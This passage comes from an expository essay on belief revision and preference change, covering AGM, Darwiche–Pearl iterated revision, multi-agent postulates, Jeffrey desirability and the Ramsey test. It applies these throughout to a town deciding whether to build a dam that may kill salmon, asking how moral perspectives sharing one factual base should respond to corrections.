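| Welfare | s < p | p and ¬s | none |
| Stewardship | p < s | s and ¬p | approve |
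| Rights | p and s level | exactly one of p and s | approve |

All three sets of factual beliefs started out the same and were revised in response to the same report, but they now differ. The stewardship verdict in favor of the dam depends on the salmon surviving, while the welfare verdict is based on the belief that they will die. With the welfare ranking, the stewardship verdict would now be against the dam. A reader who saw only the verdicts might think the disagreement between welfare and stewardship was entirely about values, when it is partly about whether the salmon will survive.

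Any difference between the factual rankings can cause this. Suppose two perspectives have the same factual beliefs but rank two factual sentences differently. We can label the sentences a and b so that the first perspective has a ≤ b and the second has b < a. If both give up a ∧ b, the second keeps a and the first loses it. So the perspectives are guaranteed to agree after every correction only if they rank all factual sentences the same way. This argument relies on a known equivalence between an agent's contractions and its entrenchment ordering, in which each determines the other. *Logical tools for handling change in agent-based systems* includes this equivalence in a table of definitions.

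### One ranking for the facts

The remedy is to use one ordering for factual sentences and keep value principles out of it. A system could do this in three steps:

1. Rank the factual worlds, meaning the combinations of truth values for p, s, c and t, once for everybody.
2. For each perspective, extend every factual world in two ways, one where building is right and one where it is wrong, and discard any extension that breaks the perspective's principles.
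3. Give each remaining extension the rank of its factual world.

After the fish survey, the nearest factual world has p, ¬s, c and t. Stewardship allows only the extension of that world where building is wrong, and rights allows only the one where it is right. Welfare allows both, so it leaves open whether building is right or wrong. These are the results required in the dam case.

If the principles entail no facts, which the shared-base design already required, step 2 always leaves at least one extension of each factual world. The perspectives then hold the same factual beliefs after any factual correction, and no correction can remove a principle.

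A perspective may still rank its own principles against each other. For example, if stewardship held the conflicting rules c → r and ¬s → ¬r, it could rank the salmon rule higher and let it override the consent rule. This ranking never has to compare a principle with a fact, so it cannot affect what the perspective believes about the river.

### Should communities keep their own rankings?

One reasonable objection to a single factual ordering is that communities trust different sources, often for good reasons. If the power company's last three forecasts were wrong, the people who lived with the results may be right to trust the river keepers more. A developer who picks the ordering could impose their own trust in official sources on everyone, and the resulting model would not be very pluralistic. Belief revision theory has no neutral ordering to offer. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM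 needs an entrenchment ordering or something similar but gives little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts.

Some communities may also reject a source altogether. *Credibility-limited revision*, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, represents this with a set of credible sentences. The agent revises its beliefs by a sentence in the set and ignores any other. If the stewardship community did not count the company's engineers as credible, it would keep believing both p and s.

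The best reply is that a source's reliability is itself a factual question. The company's record of wrong forecasts belongs in the shared base, where it should lower the entrenchment of p for everyone, including people who like the company. If the river keepers know something the official study missed, a private ranking would protect their belief, but nobody else would learn what they know.

Sometimes the available evidence will not settle a disagreement about trust. The shared ordering can then rank p and s equally. After the engineer's report, the base would contain only the claim that exactly one of them is true. Stewardship would give no verdict, because the base would not determine which stewardship rule applies, but the rights approval would stand. The system would lose a verdict that the stewards would have given, but it would no longer present a disputed fish forecast as a moral conclusion.

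The choice of ranking also depends on what the model is for. To predict what members of a community would say, a model needs that community's ranking. It can still record "the stewards believe that the salmon will survive" as a fact about the stewards without adding s to the shared base. A single ranking is appropriate for working out what stewardship values imply given the best available account of the river. A persona prompt that changes how a language model weighs evidence would mix up these two tasks.

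Voting will not always produce a shared ranking. Suppose three communities rank three facts as follows, from least to most entrenched:

- first community: s, p, c
- second community: p, c, s
- third community: c, s, p

A majority ranks s below p, a majority ranks p below c, and a majority ranks c below s. This cycle violates transitivity. Researchers in *belief merging* study other ways to combine information from several sources, but someone still has to choose the method.

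### Plausibility orderings and repeated revision

So far the town has revised its beliefs only once. A real factual base changes many times, and the ordering has to change with it. AGM gives little guidance on how the ordering should change. The standard theorem, as *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) states it, assigns a plausibility ordering to each belief set but does not require the ordering after a revision to be related to the one before.

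Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed this problem in 1997 by revising an *epistemic state* E instead of a belief set. E includes a plausibility ordering over possible worlds, and the agent's beliefs, Bel(E), are whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, gives the example of someone who believes that the sun will shine and that a beach restaurant is open. The restaurant opens all year, while weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, so a cloudy day with the restaurant open is more plausible than a sunny day with it closed. Another person could hold the same two beliefs with the opposite ordering, and would react differently on learning that the two are not both true.

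*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) states Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates as follows, where E∗α∗β means that the agent revises first by α and then by β.

| Postulate | In words | In the dam case |
|---|---|---|
| C1: if β entails α, then Bel(E∗α∗β) = Bel(E∗β) | A more specific report makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. | After "neither salmon nor trout will survive", it makes no difference that the town first heard "the salmon will not". |
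| C2: if β entails ¬α, then Bel(E∗α∗β) = Bel(E∗β) | If two reports conflict, the later one prevails, as if the earlier had never arrived. | After s, it makes no difference that the town first heard ¬s. |
| C3: if α ∈ Bel(E∗β), then α ∈ Bel(E∗α∗β) | If β alone would lead the agent to believe α, hearing α first does not prevent this. | If finding a burial mound would convince the town that there are graves, it still does so after a report of graves. |
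| C4: if ¬α ∉ Bel(E∗β), then ¬α ∉ Bel(E∗α∗β) | Hearing α first never causes the agent to reject α later. | If finding old pottery would not lead the town to deny that there are graves, it still does not after a report of graves. |

Each postulate corresponds to a condition on the ordering, C1 to CR1 and so on. CR1 requires that revision by α leave the order among the worlds where α is true unchanged, and CR2 requires the same for the worlds where α is false. When the town learns ¬s, worlds without salmon can therefore move ahead of worlds with salmon, but the order within each group stays the same. CR3 and CR4 add that a world where α is true never drops in rank relative to one where α is false.

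These conditions leave room for many ways to revise. Three of the best known are:

- *Natural revision* moves the most plausible worlds where α is true to the front and leaves the rest as they were.
- *Lexicographic revision* puts every world where α is true ahead of every world where it is false.
- *Restrained revision*, which Booth and Meyer introduced, moves the most plausible worlds where α is true to the front, then breaks any ties among the remaining worlds in favor of α.

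### When a fact is denied and then reinstated

Suppose a survey shows that the salmon will die (¬s), and a later recount shows that they will survive (s). Since s contradicts ¬s, C2 requires that Bel(E∗¬s∗s) = Bel(E∗s). The town believed s at the start, so revising by s alone would have changed none of its beliefs. All the original beliefs and verdicts therefore return. This holds for natural, lexicographic and restrained revision, because all three satisfy C2.

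This is a good result in the dam case, because p and s are both restored and the stewardship and welfare theories both support approval again. In a merged design, however, the same property can hide a mistake. If the stewardship theory wrongly kept its approval while it contained ¬s, it would look normal after the recount, and a developer who tested the system only at the end would miss the error.

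C2 can also bring back too much, much as recovery does. Suppose again that the beliefs about salmon and trout came from one old study, and that the town gave up both when the survey discredited that study. The recount covers only salmon. C2 still restores the belief that the trout will survive, because the town held it before the survey. If an anglers' perspective approves of the dam because the trout will survive, its approval returns with no evidence behind it. Under C2, the town revises its beliefs as if the survey had never happened, even though the recount did not correct what the survey showed about the old study.

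The three methods differ in the ordering that they leave behind, which affects how the town responds to the next surprise. Let f mean "the river's flow is far lower than the gauges showed". The town starts out believing that the gauges are right. If they were wrong, it would have no idea what would happen to the salmon. There are four kinds of world:

- A: the salmon survive and the flow is normal
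- B: the salmon die and the flow is normal
- C: the salmon survive and the flow is low
- D: the salmon die and the flow is low

At the start, A is the most plausible, followed by B, then C and D, which are tied. In the table, "<" means "is more plausible than".

| Stage | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A < B < C = D | A < B < C = D | A < B < C = D |
| After ¬s | B < A < C = D | B < D < A < C | B < A < D < C |
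| After s | A < B < C = D | A < C < B < D | A < B < D < C |
| Beliefs after f | no opinion on the salmon | the salmon survive | the salmon die |
| Stewardship verdict | none | approve | oppose |

The three methods leave the town with the same beliefs after the recount, but with three different beliefs about the salmon after the discovery about the gauges. Stewardship then leads to a different verdict under each method.

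The restrained result is the strangest, because the town goes back to the first survey's conclusion, which the recount had overturned. Booth and Meyer prove that their method does this in general. If an agent hears α, then ¬α, and then something it would have disbelieved after either report, the second report loses its effect and the first one counts. Here, the first survey broke the tie between C and D, and the recount did not reverse that.

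The right result depends on why the town went back to believing s. If the surveyors admitted they had made up their figures, the town should hold the beliefs it would have held without any survey, which is the result natural revision gives here. If the recount was strong new evidence that would hold even at low flow, the result of lexicographic revision is better. Each of the three methods treats these cases alike, because the input in both is just s.

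### Choosing a method of revision

Natural revision does well in that example but badly in others. Suppose the town has no opinion about graves, learns that there are some, and then learns that the salmon will die. Natural revision makes the town stop believing that there are graves. When the town learned of the graves, natural revision moved only the most plausible worlds with graves to the front, and the salmon survive in all of those. Among the worlds where the salmon die, graves are still as likely as not. A perspective that opposes flooding graves would needlessly lose its verdict because of a report about salmon. Darwiche and Pearl made the same objection with an animal that looks like a bird and turns out to be red. When an expert says that it is not a bird, natural revision makes the observer stop believing that it is red.

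Lexicographic and restrained revision both keep the belief about the graves. They satisfy a stronger postulate, often called *independence*: if β alone would not lead the agent to reject α, then an agent who hears α and then β still believes α. Booth and Meyer argue that Darwiche and Pearl's own reasons for rejecting natural revision support this postulate.

Lexicographic revision can give recent information too much weight. In Booth and Meyer's example, a visitor to a wildlife park sees a distant animal that is clearly red. A local then says that if it is red, it is a bird. The animal comes closer and is obviously not a bird. Lexicographic revision makes the visitor conclude that the animal is not red, because the local's remark is more recent than the visitor's observation. Restrained revision keeps the visitor's belief that the animal is red.

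Restrained revision also gives an awkward result in a case from Darwiche and Pearl. A detective believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then gets persuasive evidence against John, and later against Mary. Under restrained revision, the detective concludes that only Mary did it. Darwiche and Pearl think the detective should conclude that both were involved, as lexicographic revision implies.

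I doubt that any one method will suit every kind of correction, and Booth and Meyer themselves propose choosing by context.

None of the three methods can make two worlds equally plausible once they differ in plausibility. Liberatore shows this for lexicographic revision, which can reverse their order, and it follows from the definitions of natural and restrained revision. No sequence of revisions can return an agent to complete ignorance either, because every revision adds a belief. If the town withdraws both surveys and wants to be undecided again, it needs contraction.

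Perspectives that share facts must therefore share a method of revision as well as an ordering. If welfare used natural revision and stewardship used lexicographic revision, they would agree on the facts at first but disagree about the salmon once the gauges turned out to be wrong. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) notes that under all three methods, an agent's beliefs after two revisions depend only on how it would respond to single revisions. Two perspectives that use the same method and respond identically to any one correction will therefore agree after two.

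### Agents with beliefs about one another

Perspectives in a shared-base design have no factual beliefs of their own. The problem becomes harder if each is an agent that can be wrong about the facts and about what the others believe. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) extends the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates to this setting. It represents everyone's beliefs in a single *Kripke model*, a set of possible worlds with arrows showing which worlds each agent considers possible. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that its arrows reach from the actual one. Following the arrows further gives beliefs about beliefs.

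Each revision gives one agent a new belief about the world. The extended version of C2 requires that if an agent accepts α and then something that contradicts α, every agent ends up with the same beliefs about the world as if the first revision had not happened. This postulate causes much of the difficulty for the three methods that Thielscher and Son test.

Their first method resets the whole model whenever an agent learns something that contradicts its beliefs. Suppose Anna has no opinion about whether the salmon will survive, while Ben believes that household bills will fall. Anna hears that the salmon will die and then that they will survive. The second report contradicts what she now believes, so the reset erases Ben's belief about the bills, although nobody has told him anything. If Anna had heard only the second report, Ben would have kept his belief. The method satisfies all the extended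 AGM postulates but violates the extended C2 and independence.

The second method does not change Ben's beliefs about the world. If a report is compatible with Anna's beliefs, the method discards the worlds that conflict with the report. If not, it changes each world that she considers possible to fit the report. Suppose Anna thinks that the salmon and the trout will either both survive or both die. If she hears only that the salmon will survive, she concludes that the trout will too. But if she first hears that the salmon will die, she discards the world where both survive. When she then hears that the salmon will survive, the method changes only the salmon's fate in the remaining world, so she believes that the salmon will survive and the trout will die. Thielscher and Son prove that the method satisfies the extended C2 for simple reports if Anna already had an opinion on the subject, but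 not in general.

Their third method skips the discarding step and changes every world that Anna considers possible. They state a theorem that it satisfies all the postulates, but in their closing discussion they say their results cover most of the postulates, not all. Anna's case suggests that the theorem is too strong. When she hears that the salmon will survive, the world where both species survive stays as it is, and the world where both die becomes one where only the trout die, so she has no opinion about whether the trout will survive. But the report was compatible with her beliefs, so the extended version of K∗4 requires her to conclude that they will. Update works by changing each world separately, which gives the wrong answer when Anna's beliefs are corrected but the river hasn't changed.

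A plausibility ordering would help, because Anna could rank the world where both species survive as less plausible instead of discarding it, and return to it after the second report. Thielscher and Son suggest that such orderings may be necessary, but their models have none. They contrast their approach with that of Baltag and Smets, who give each agent a plausibility ordering in advance. But if those orderings differed on factual sentences, the agents could again draw different factual conclusions from the same report.

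Even a method that satisfied every extended postulate would not guarantee that agents hold the same factual beliefs. In the second and third methods, a report to Anna leaves Ben's beliefs about the world unchanged, which is right when only she has heard the news. A correction to a shared factual base has to reach every agent, and each should also know that the others have received it. Such a correction is closer to a public announcement, and Thielscher and Son leave the relation between announcements and their postulates for future work.

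## Fixed preferences, changing judgments

The yes-or-no rules produced no verdict on welfare once the town gave up on the salmon, because they could not weigh lower bills against lost fish. A preference ordering over outcomes can weigh the two, and it also explains how a judgment about what to do can reverse while the values behind it stay the same.

### Two orderings

Lang and van der Torre give an agent two orderings of possible worlds, one by how plausible they are and one by how much the agent likes them. When the agent learns a fact, it revises only the plausibility ordering.

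The sushi example has four worlds, since the diner may eat or not and the fish may be fresh or old. The diner likes eating fresh sushi best and eating old sushi least, with the two worlds without eating tied in between. At first, both worlds with fresh fish are more plausible than either world with old fish. To judge whether eating is better than not eating, the diner compares the most plausible world with eating to the most plausible world without it.

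| | Most plausible world with eating | Most plausible world without eating | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | eat, fresh fish | don't eat, fresh fish | eat |
| After learning that the fish is old | eat, old fish | don't eat, old fish | don't eat |

The judgment reverses, but the diner still likes eating fresh sushi best, even though that world is now implausible.

### From worlds to propositions

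In the sushi example, each side of the comparison has a single most plausible world. If there are several, the agent needs a rule for *lifting* preferences from worlds to sets of worlds. Lang and van der Torre consider three:

- *Strong*: every world on the preferred side is better than every world on the other.
- *Optimistic*: the best world on the preferred side is better than the best on the other.
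- *Pessimistic*: the worst world on the preferred side is better than the worst on the other.

The agent also has to choose which worlds to compare. Craig Boutilier's approach takes the most plausible worlds overall and divides them into those where the proposition is true and those where it is false. If a council is sure it will build the dam, all of those worlds have a dam, so the council has no preference either way. The alternative compares the most plausible worlds with a dam to the most plausible worlds without one, even if the second group is far-fetched. That suits verdicts better, since a council should be able to regret a decision it expects to make.

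The table uses this second approach. "Pref α" means the agent prefers α to ¬α, "Bel α" means the agent believes α, and [∗α] means "after revision by α". CR1 to CR4 are Darwiche and Pearl's conditions on how the plausibility ordering may change.

| Property | In words | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
| P1: if Pref α, then [∗α] Pref α | Learning that you have what you wanted does not stop you preferring it. | CR1 and CR2; any lifting |
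| P2: if Pref α, then [∗¬α] Pref α | Nor does learning that you will not get it. | CR1 and CR2; any lifting |
| P3: if Pref α, and β is true in some of the most plausible ¬α-worlds, then [∗(α ∨ β)] Pref α | The preference survives news that narrows down the alternatives to α. | CR1 to CR4; strong or optimistic lifting |
| P4: if Pref α, and β is true in some of the most plausible α-worlds, then [∗(¬α ∨ β)] Pref α | It survives news that narrows down the ways in which α could be true. | CR1 to CR4; strong or pessimistic lifting |
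| P5: if Bel α and Pref β, then [∗α] Pref β | Learning what you already believed changes no preference. | Such news leaves the whole plausibility ordering unchanged; any lifting |
| P6: if Pref β, and α is true in all the most plausible β-worlds and all the most plausible ¬β-worlds, then [∗α] Pref β | News that you expected whichever way β turned out changes nothing. | CR1, CR3 and CR4; any lifting |

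The table corrects two slips in the published version. Lang and van der Torre's P4 requires β to be false in some of the most plausible α-worlds, so the news could rule out all of those worlds and reverse the preference. They also require CR4 without CR3, so a world that was strictly more plausible than another can become only equally plausible, which is enough to make P3 and P6 fail.

P1 and P2 hold because news about α moves the α-worlds as a block and the ¬α-worlds as a block, so the most plausible worlds on each side stay the same. A cruder method that made all the ¬α-worlds equally plausible could violate P1. After learning that the dam will go ahead, the town would no longer know which alternatives had been realistic, and an optimist might start to prefer not building because of some wonderful but far-fetched alternative.

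The restriction on P3 matters for a pessimist. Suppose a pessimistic town prefers the dam because the valley might otherwise become either a park or a mine. It then learns that without the dam, the valley will become a park. This rules out the mine, which was the worst alternative, so the town may stop preferring the dam. P4 has the opposite restriction. An optimist who supports the dam because it might come in under budget may withdraw that support on learning that it won't.

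### How expected news can reverse a preference

P5 looks harmless, but it fails under some ordinary methods of revision. Lang and van der Torre's counterexample uses abstract letters, and the following story has the same structure. A town expects to build the dam and to receive a state grant. It thinks that if it did not build, it would probably get no grant. Its orderings are:

- Plausibility, from most to least: dam and grant; dam, no grant; no dam, no grant; no dam, but a grant.
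- Preference, from best to worst: no dam, but a grant; dam and grant; no dam, no grant; dam, no grant.

The town compares "dam and grant" with "no dam, no grant" and prefers to build. Then the state confirms the grant. Lexicographic revision now ranks both worlds with a grant as more plausible than both worlds without one. The most plausible world without a dam therefore includes a grant, and the town likes that world best, so it turns against the dam even though it already expected the grant.

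Natural revision leaves the ordering unchanged here, and so does restrained revision, since there are no ties to break. Under both, the town still wants the dam. The sentence "the grant will come" is ambiguous, so which result is right depends on what the state meant. The reversal is correct if the grant will arrive whether or not the town builds, but it is a mistake if the state was confirming a grant for the dam.

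The example also depends on the town's confidence that it will build. Lang and van der Torre show that if building and not building are both among the most plausible possibilities, expected news that leaves the most plausible worlds unchanged cannot reverse the preference. A system that evaluates a proposal should therefore treat the decision as open.

Judgments are less secure when news is merely compatible with the agent's beliefs. K∗4 guarantees that such news removes no beliefs, but the news can still reverse a judgment. A stewardship optimist with no opinion about whether the salmon will survive would approve of the dam because they might, and would oppose it on learning that they won't. Strong lifting avoids such reversals by giving no verdict until all the most plausible cases support the same one.

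### Adding probabilities

The two-ordering model uses only the most plausible worlds. If the salmon will probably survive, its result is the same whether the chance of losing them is 1% or 40%. A numerical model can account for the difference.

Let u(w) be the *utility* of world w, a number for how good that world is from one perspective. The *desirability* of a proposition A is the average utility of the worlds where A is true, weighted by their probability given A:

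V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w), summing over all worlds w.

The formula comes from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) extends to changing preferences. Each perspective has its own u, and P comes from the shared factual base.

Suppose the dam is certain to lower bills, and that not building it has a value of 0. In terms of welfare, the savings are worth 100 and losing the salmon subtracts 160. In terms of stewardship, the figures are 40 and 200. An early study estimates a 0.1 chance that the dam will destroy the salmon run. For welfare, building is worth 100 if the salmon survive and 100 − 160 = −60 if they die, so its desirability is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−60) = 84. Later surveys raise the estimated risk to 0.3 and then to 0.8.

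| Chance that the dam destroys the salmon run | Welfare | Stewardship |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84, approve | 20, approve |
| 0.3 | 52, approve | −20, oppose |
| 0.8 | −28, oppose | −120, oppose |

If q is the risk to the salmon, the totals are 100 − 160q for welfare and 40 − 200q for stewardship. Each verdict reverses where its total is zero, which is at q = 100/160 = 0.625 for welfare and q = 40/200 = 0.2 for stewardship. A new estimate reverses a verdict only if it crosses that perspective's threshold. The rise from 0.1 to 0.3 crosses only the stewardship threshold, so only the stewardship verdict should change. The rise from 0.3 to 0.8 crosses only the welfare threshold, so only the welfare verdict should change.

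The first survey still lowers welfare's total from 84 to 52. Checking only the verdicts would not show whether a system had taken the survey into account. The difference would show up later if the savings also became uncertain, with a chance of 0.5. Welfare's total would then be 50 − 48 = 2 at a risk of 0.3, but 34 for a system that still used a risk of 0.1.

The thresholds also show when a disagreement is about values. Between 0.2 and 0.625, the welfare and stewardship perspectives lead to different judgments from the same facts. Below 0.2 both lead to approval, and above 0.625 both lead to opposition, so a good enough survey could end the dispute without changing anyone's values. The utility totals can't be compared across perspectives, since multiplying every welfare utility by ten would leave the welfare threshold at 0.625.

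Jeffrey's V measures how good it would be to *learn* that A is true, which can differ from how good it would be to *make* A true. If the council would approve the dam only after its biologists had privately concluded that the salmon were safe, approval would be good news about the salmon but would do nothing to protect them. The calculation above avoids this problem by using the survey's estimate of what the dam would do.

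The rights perspective also calls for caution, because its rule gives permission to build, and a permission is not obviously a quantity that can be traded against other goods. A developer could assign it a number, but many people who believe in rights would say the number misrepresents their view. For them, a rule applied to the shared facts is still the better model.

### Bradley's three models

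Stewardship's reversal at 0.3 involved new information but no new values. The economist Gary Becker held that this pattern is general and that fixed, universal tastes can explain people's choices. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2008) tests this idea by comparing three models, each of which allows more to change than the last.

*Classical conditioning* applies when the agent becomes certain of A. The new probability of X is its old probability given A. The new desirability of X is V(X ∧ A) − V(A) + V(⊤), where ⊤ is a logical truth. Only the first term depends on X, so the agent now ranks options as it previously ranked them on the supposition that A was true. Bradley's example is a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. After learning the menu by phone, the guest adopts the preference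 they already had for that menu.

*Jeffrey conditioning* covers uncertain evidence. Divide the possibilities into exclusive cases A₁, A₂ and so on, and suppose that experience changes their probabilities. Then:

P′(X) = Σ P(X | Aᵢ) × P′(Aᵢ)

V′(X) = Σ V(X ∧ Aᵢ) × P′(Aᵢ | X) − k

Here a prime marks a new value, and k is the same for every X, so it cancels when the agent compares options. The model lets both prior beliefs and information change but keeps fundamental desires fixed. The dam calculation fits this model, with three cases: the dam is built and the salmon survive, the dam is built and they die, and the dam is not built.

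*Generalized conditioning* lets the desirability of the cases themselves change too:

V′(X) = Σ [V(X ∧ Aᵢ) + V′(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × P′(Aᵢ | X)

Suppose the welfare valuation changes so that losing the salmon subtracts 400 instead of 160, while the risk stays at 0.3. Building the dam and losing the salmon then scores 240 lower, so the total for building falls by 0.3 × 240 = 72, from 52 to −20. Welfare now weighs against building the dam.

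Bradley also distinguishes two ways information can affect a preference. It may change what the agent expects an option to lead to, as the fish survey does. Or it may concern something that affects how good the option is but that the option does not influence. Someone with hay fever will be keener to eat lunch outside after hearing that the pollen count is low, although eating outside has no effect on pollen. Similarly, a forecast of high fuel prices could make the dam more attractive.

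### Revising preferences directly

Sven Ove Hansson's model leaves out beliefs and applies AGM's approach directly to preferences. The input is a new preference, such as "not building is better than the dam", instead of a fact. The agent may also drop a preference, or add or remove an option. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) explains that revision must accept the new preference, keep the whole set consistent and otherwise change as little as possible. In the simplest version, that means changing the fewest comparisons between pairs of options.

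Suppose the town can build a dam, build a smaller weir or do nothing, and prefers them in that order. It then comes to prefer doing nothing to the dam. Three strict orderings include the new preference:

1. weir, nothing, dam
2. nothing, dam, weir
3. nothing, weir, dam

The first two orderings each reverse two of the original comparisons, and the third reverses all three. Hansson's rule therefore excludes the third but leaves the first two tied. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, break such ties by ranking the comparisons themselves, much as entrenchment ranks beliefs. If the town is more attached to "dam over weir" than to "weir over nothing", the result is the second ordering.

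Grüne-Yanoff argues that Bradley's Bayesian model handles this kind of change badly. People often begin by changing their minds about one pair of options, but the model starts with new desirabilities for every case. It therefore does not address the main question of how one reversal should affect the other preferences. It also does not account for how similar each candidate ordering is to the old one, or for which options the agent had never compared.

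Adding a measure of similarity to the Bayesian model may not help. Under one natural measure, based on differences in desirability, all three orderings above are equally close to the original. Another measure counts how many options receive a new number. Under that measure, moving the best of four options to the bottom is a minimal change, although it reverses three comparisons.

These criticisms concern what Grüne-Yanoff calls *pure* preference change, in which beliefs stay the same. For factual corrections, the comparison favors Bradley. Suppose welfare values the weir's savings at 50, and both structures start with a 0.1 risk of destroying the salmon run. The dam is worth 84, the weir 34 and doing nothing 0. A survey then raises the dam's risk to 0.8, which makes it worth −28. The right ordering depends on what the survey found about the weir:

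| Weir's risk after the survey | Value of the weir | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | weir, nothing, dam |
| 0.4 | −14 | nothing, weir, dam |
| 0.8 | −78 | nothing, dam, weir |

Hansson's rule excludes the correct ordering in the middle row, where all three comparisons should reverse even though welfare's values haven't changed. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that a good reason can justify a larger change and that Hansson's model has trouble representing such reasons. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, likewise object that the model cannot represent preferences that change because beliefs do.

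Hansson's model is more useful when people change their values, for example when a community revises a principle because it finds a verdict unacceptable. People then have some reason to be cautious because, as Grüne-Yanoff points out, unnecessary changes take effort, discard the results of past reasoning and disrupt long-term plans.

### Telling changed values from new information

Neither a changed verdict nor the total behind it is enough to show whether values have changed. Welfare's total falls to −20 if its values change so that losing the salmon counts as 400 instead of 160, with the risk at 0.3. The total also falls to −20 if the loss still counts as 160 but the risk rises to 0.75.

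The difference appears when the facts are held fixed. Bradley's principle is that changing the probabilities of the cases should not change how desirable they are relative to one another. Hearing which course the head of department plans to assign should not affect how much more a lecturer would enjoy teaching decision theory than introductory logic. Similarly, for welfare, building with living salmon should remain 160 better than building with dead salmon, whatever a survey finds about the risk. If the gap grows to 400, the threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.25. A developer can therefore test for such a shift by asking for the verdict at several stated levels of risk, before and after the correction. If the threshold has not changed, new information is enough to explain the new verdict.

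A threshold that moves is weaker evidence, because the cases may leave out relevant facts. Suppose 100 of the 160 points welfare assigns to losing the salmon are for jobs at a cannery. The town then learns that the cannery will close whatever happens to the fish. Losing the salmon now counts only 60 points against the dam, less than the savings count for it, so welfare favors the dam even if the salmon are certain to die. The threshold has disappeared, but welfare gives fish and jobs the same weight as before. Lang and van der Torre make a similar point about the sushi. If the model had no sentence about freshness, the diner's preferences over worlds would seem to have changed.

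Adding detail can therefore turn an apparent change of values into a change of information, but it can also become an excuse never to admit that values have changed. Lang and van der Torre discuss a woman looking for a flat who considers price more important than quality until she wins ten million dollars. Her values may be constant if the model includes her wealth, but they have changed if it doesn't. Including her wealth seems better here, because it explains the change and would probably have the same effect on other people. Such a fact is harder to find when someone simply grows tired of a brand of mustard.

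The experience of learning something can also change an agent's values, independently of what the agent learned. Bradley notes that someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may change their attitudes in ways the fact alone would not justify. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) represents some of these changes as shifts in which features of the options motivate the agent. A photograph of dead salmon attached to the survey might make stewardship concerns more prominent to a reader who already knew the risk. A developer could separate the photograph's effect from that of the survey result by presenting the result with and without the photograph.

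Some discoveries add a possibility the agent had never considered. Cadilhac and colleagues imagine someone who prefers fish to soup, then tastes turmeric for the first time and prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. Her old preferences did not cover turmeric, so revised probabilities for cases she had already considered cannot explain the change. The graves in the valley may be such a discovery for a perspective that has never included a value for flooding them.

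## When facts and value judgments cannot be revised separately

The shared-base design stores facts and value principles separately, but some sentences do not clearly belong with either. "If the salmon die, the dam is wrong" can be a principle or a conclusion that depends on other facts. "The dam would be good" looks like something a person could believe to some degree, just like "bills will fall". "Flooding the village would be cruel" both describes the flooding and condemns it. If a system stores such sentences among its factual beliefs, correcting the facts can accidentally change its values or lead to a contradiction.

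### Conditional verdicts as beliefs

The arrow in the town's rules has a weak meaning, so ¬s → ¬r rules out only the case where the salmon die and building is still right. A town that believes s is committed to both ¬s → r and ¬s → ¬r, since s entails each of them. But people usually want to know which verdict the town would reach if it learned that the salmon would die.

Let A > B be a conditional with this stronger meaning. The *Ramsey test*, which Robert Stalnaker developed from a suggestion by F. P. Ramsey, gives the condition for accepting it:

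A > B ∈ K exactly when B ∈ K∗A.

For example, a steward accepts "if the salmon die, the dam is wrong" (¬s > ¬r) because, on learning ¬s, the steward would conclude ¬r.

Gärdenfors showed in *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986) that the test, though intuitive, conflicts with the AGM postulates. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* uses only two of them: K∗4 (revising by a sentence compatible with existing beliefs removes none of them) and K∗5 (revising by a consistent sentence gives a consistent result).

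The engineer's finding can illustrate the proof. Let e be "p and s are not both true", and let K be the beliefs of a town that has no opinion yet about p, s or any connection between them.

1. Suppose the town learns only p. Its beliefs are now K + p, and e is compatible with them. By K∗4, the town would keep p on learning e, and would conclude that the salmon will die. By the Ramsey test, K + p contains e > (p ∧ ¬s).
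2. Suppose the town instead learns only s. By the same reasoning, K + s contains e > (s ∧ ¬p).
3. Suppose the town learns both. K + (p ∧ s) includes everything in K + p and everything in K + s, so it contains both conditionals.
4. The engineer now reports e. By the Ramsey test, the revised beliefs include both p ∧ ¬s and s ∧ ¬p, which contradict each other. But e is consistent, so this violates K∗5.

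The same argument works for any belief set that leaves open three mutually exclusive possibilities, as K does with p ∧ s, p ∧ ¬s and s ∧ ¬p. Almost every realistic belief set leaves open three such possibilities.

If K also includes the stewardship rules, the contradiction extends to the verdicts. In step 1 the town accepts "if the engineer is right, the dam is wrong", and in step 2 it accepts "if the engineer is right, the dam is right". A town that has learned both facts is committed to both conditionals.

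The reasoning goes wrong at step 3, which relies on a consequence of the Ramsey test called *monotonicity*: if one belief set includes another, it must still include the other after both are revised by the same sentence. So a person who knows more would have to draw every conclusion from a piece of news that a person who knows less would draw. Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* gives a counterexample. Someone expects an old oak to survive if there is a storm tomorrow. When they learn that the tree has termites, they drop that conditional, even though this contradicts nothing they believed about the facts.

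Conditional verdicts behave the same way. On the earlier welfare figures, the dam's total value is −60 if the salmon die, so someone who holds these values accepts "if the salmon die, the dam is wrong". Then the town learns that the dam will also prevent floods, a benefit worth 80. The total is now 20 even if the salmon die, so the town should give up the conditional verdict. But the news about floods didn't contradict anything the town believed, so if the verdict is stored as a belief, K∗4 requires the town to keep it.

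Contraction has a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hotel guest who believes that the person next door is totally deaf. A guest who gives up this belief gains a reason to accept "if I practice the trumpet at midnight, I will keep my neighbor awake". If that conditional counts as a belief, contraction has added a belief, which AGM does not allow.

### Ways out of Gärdenfors's result

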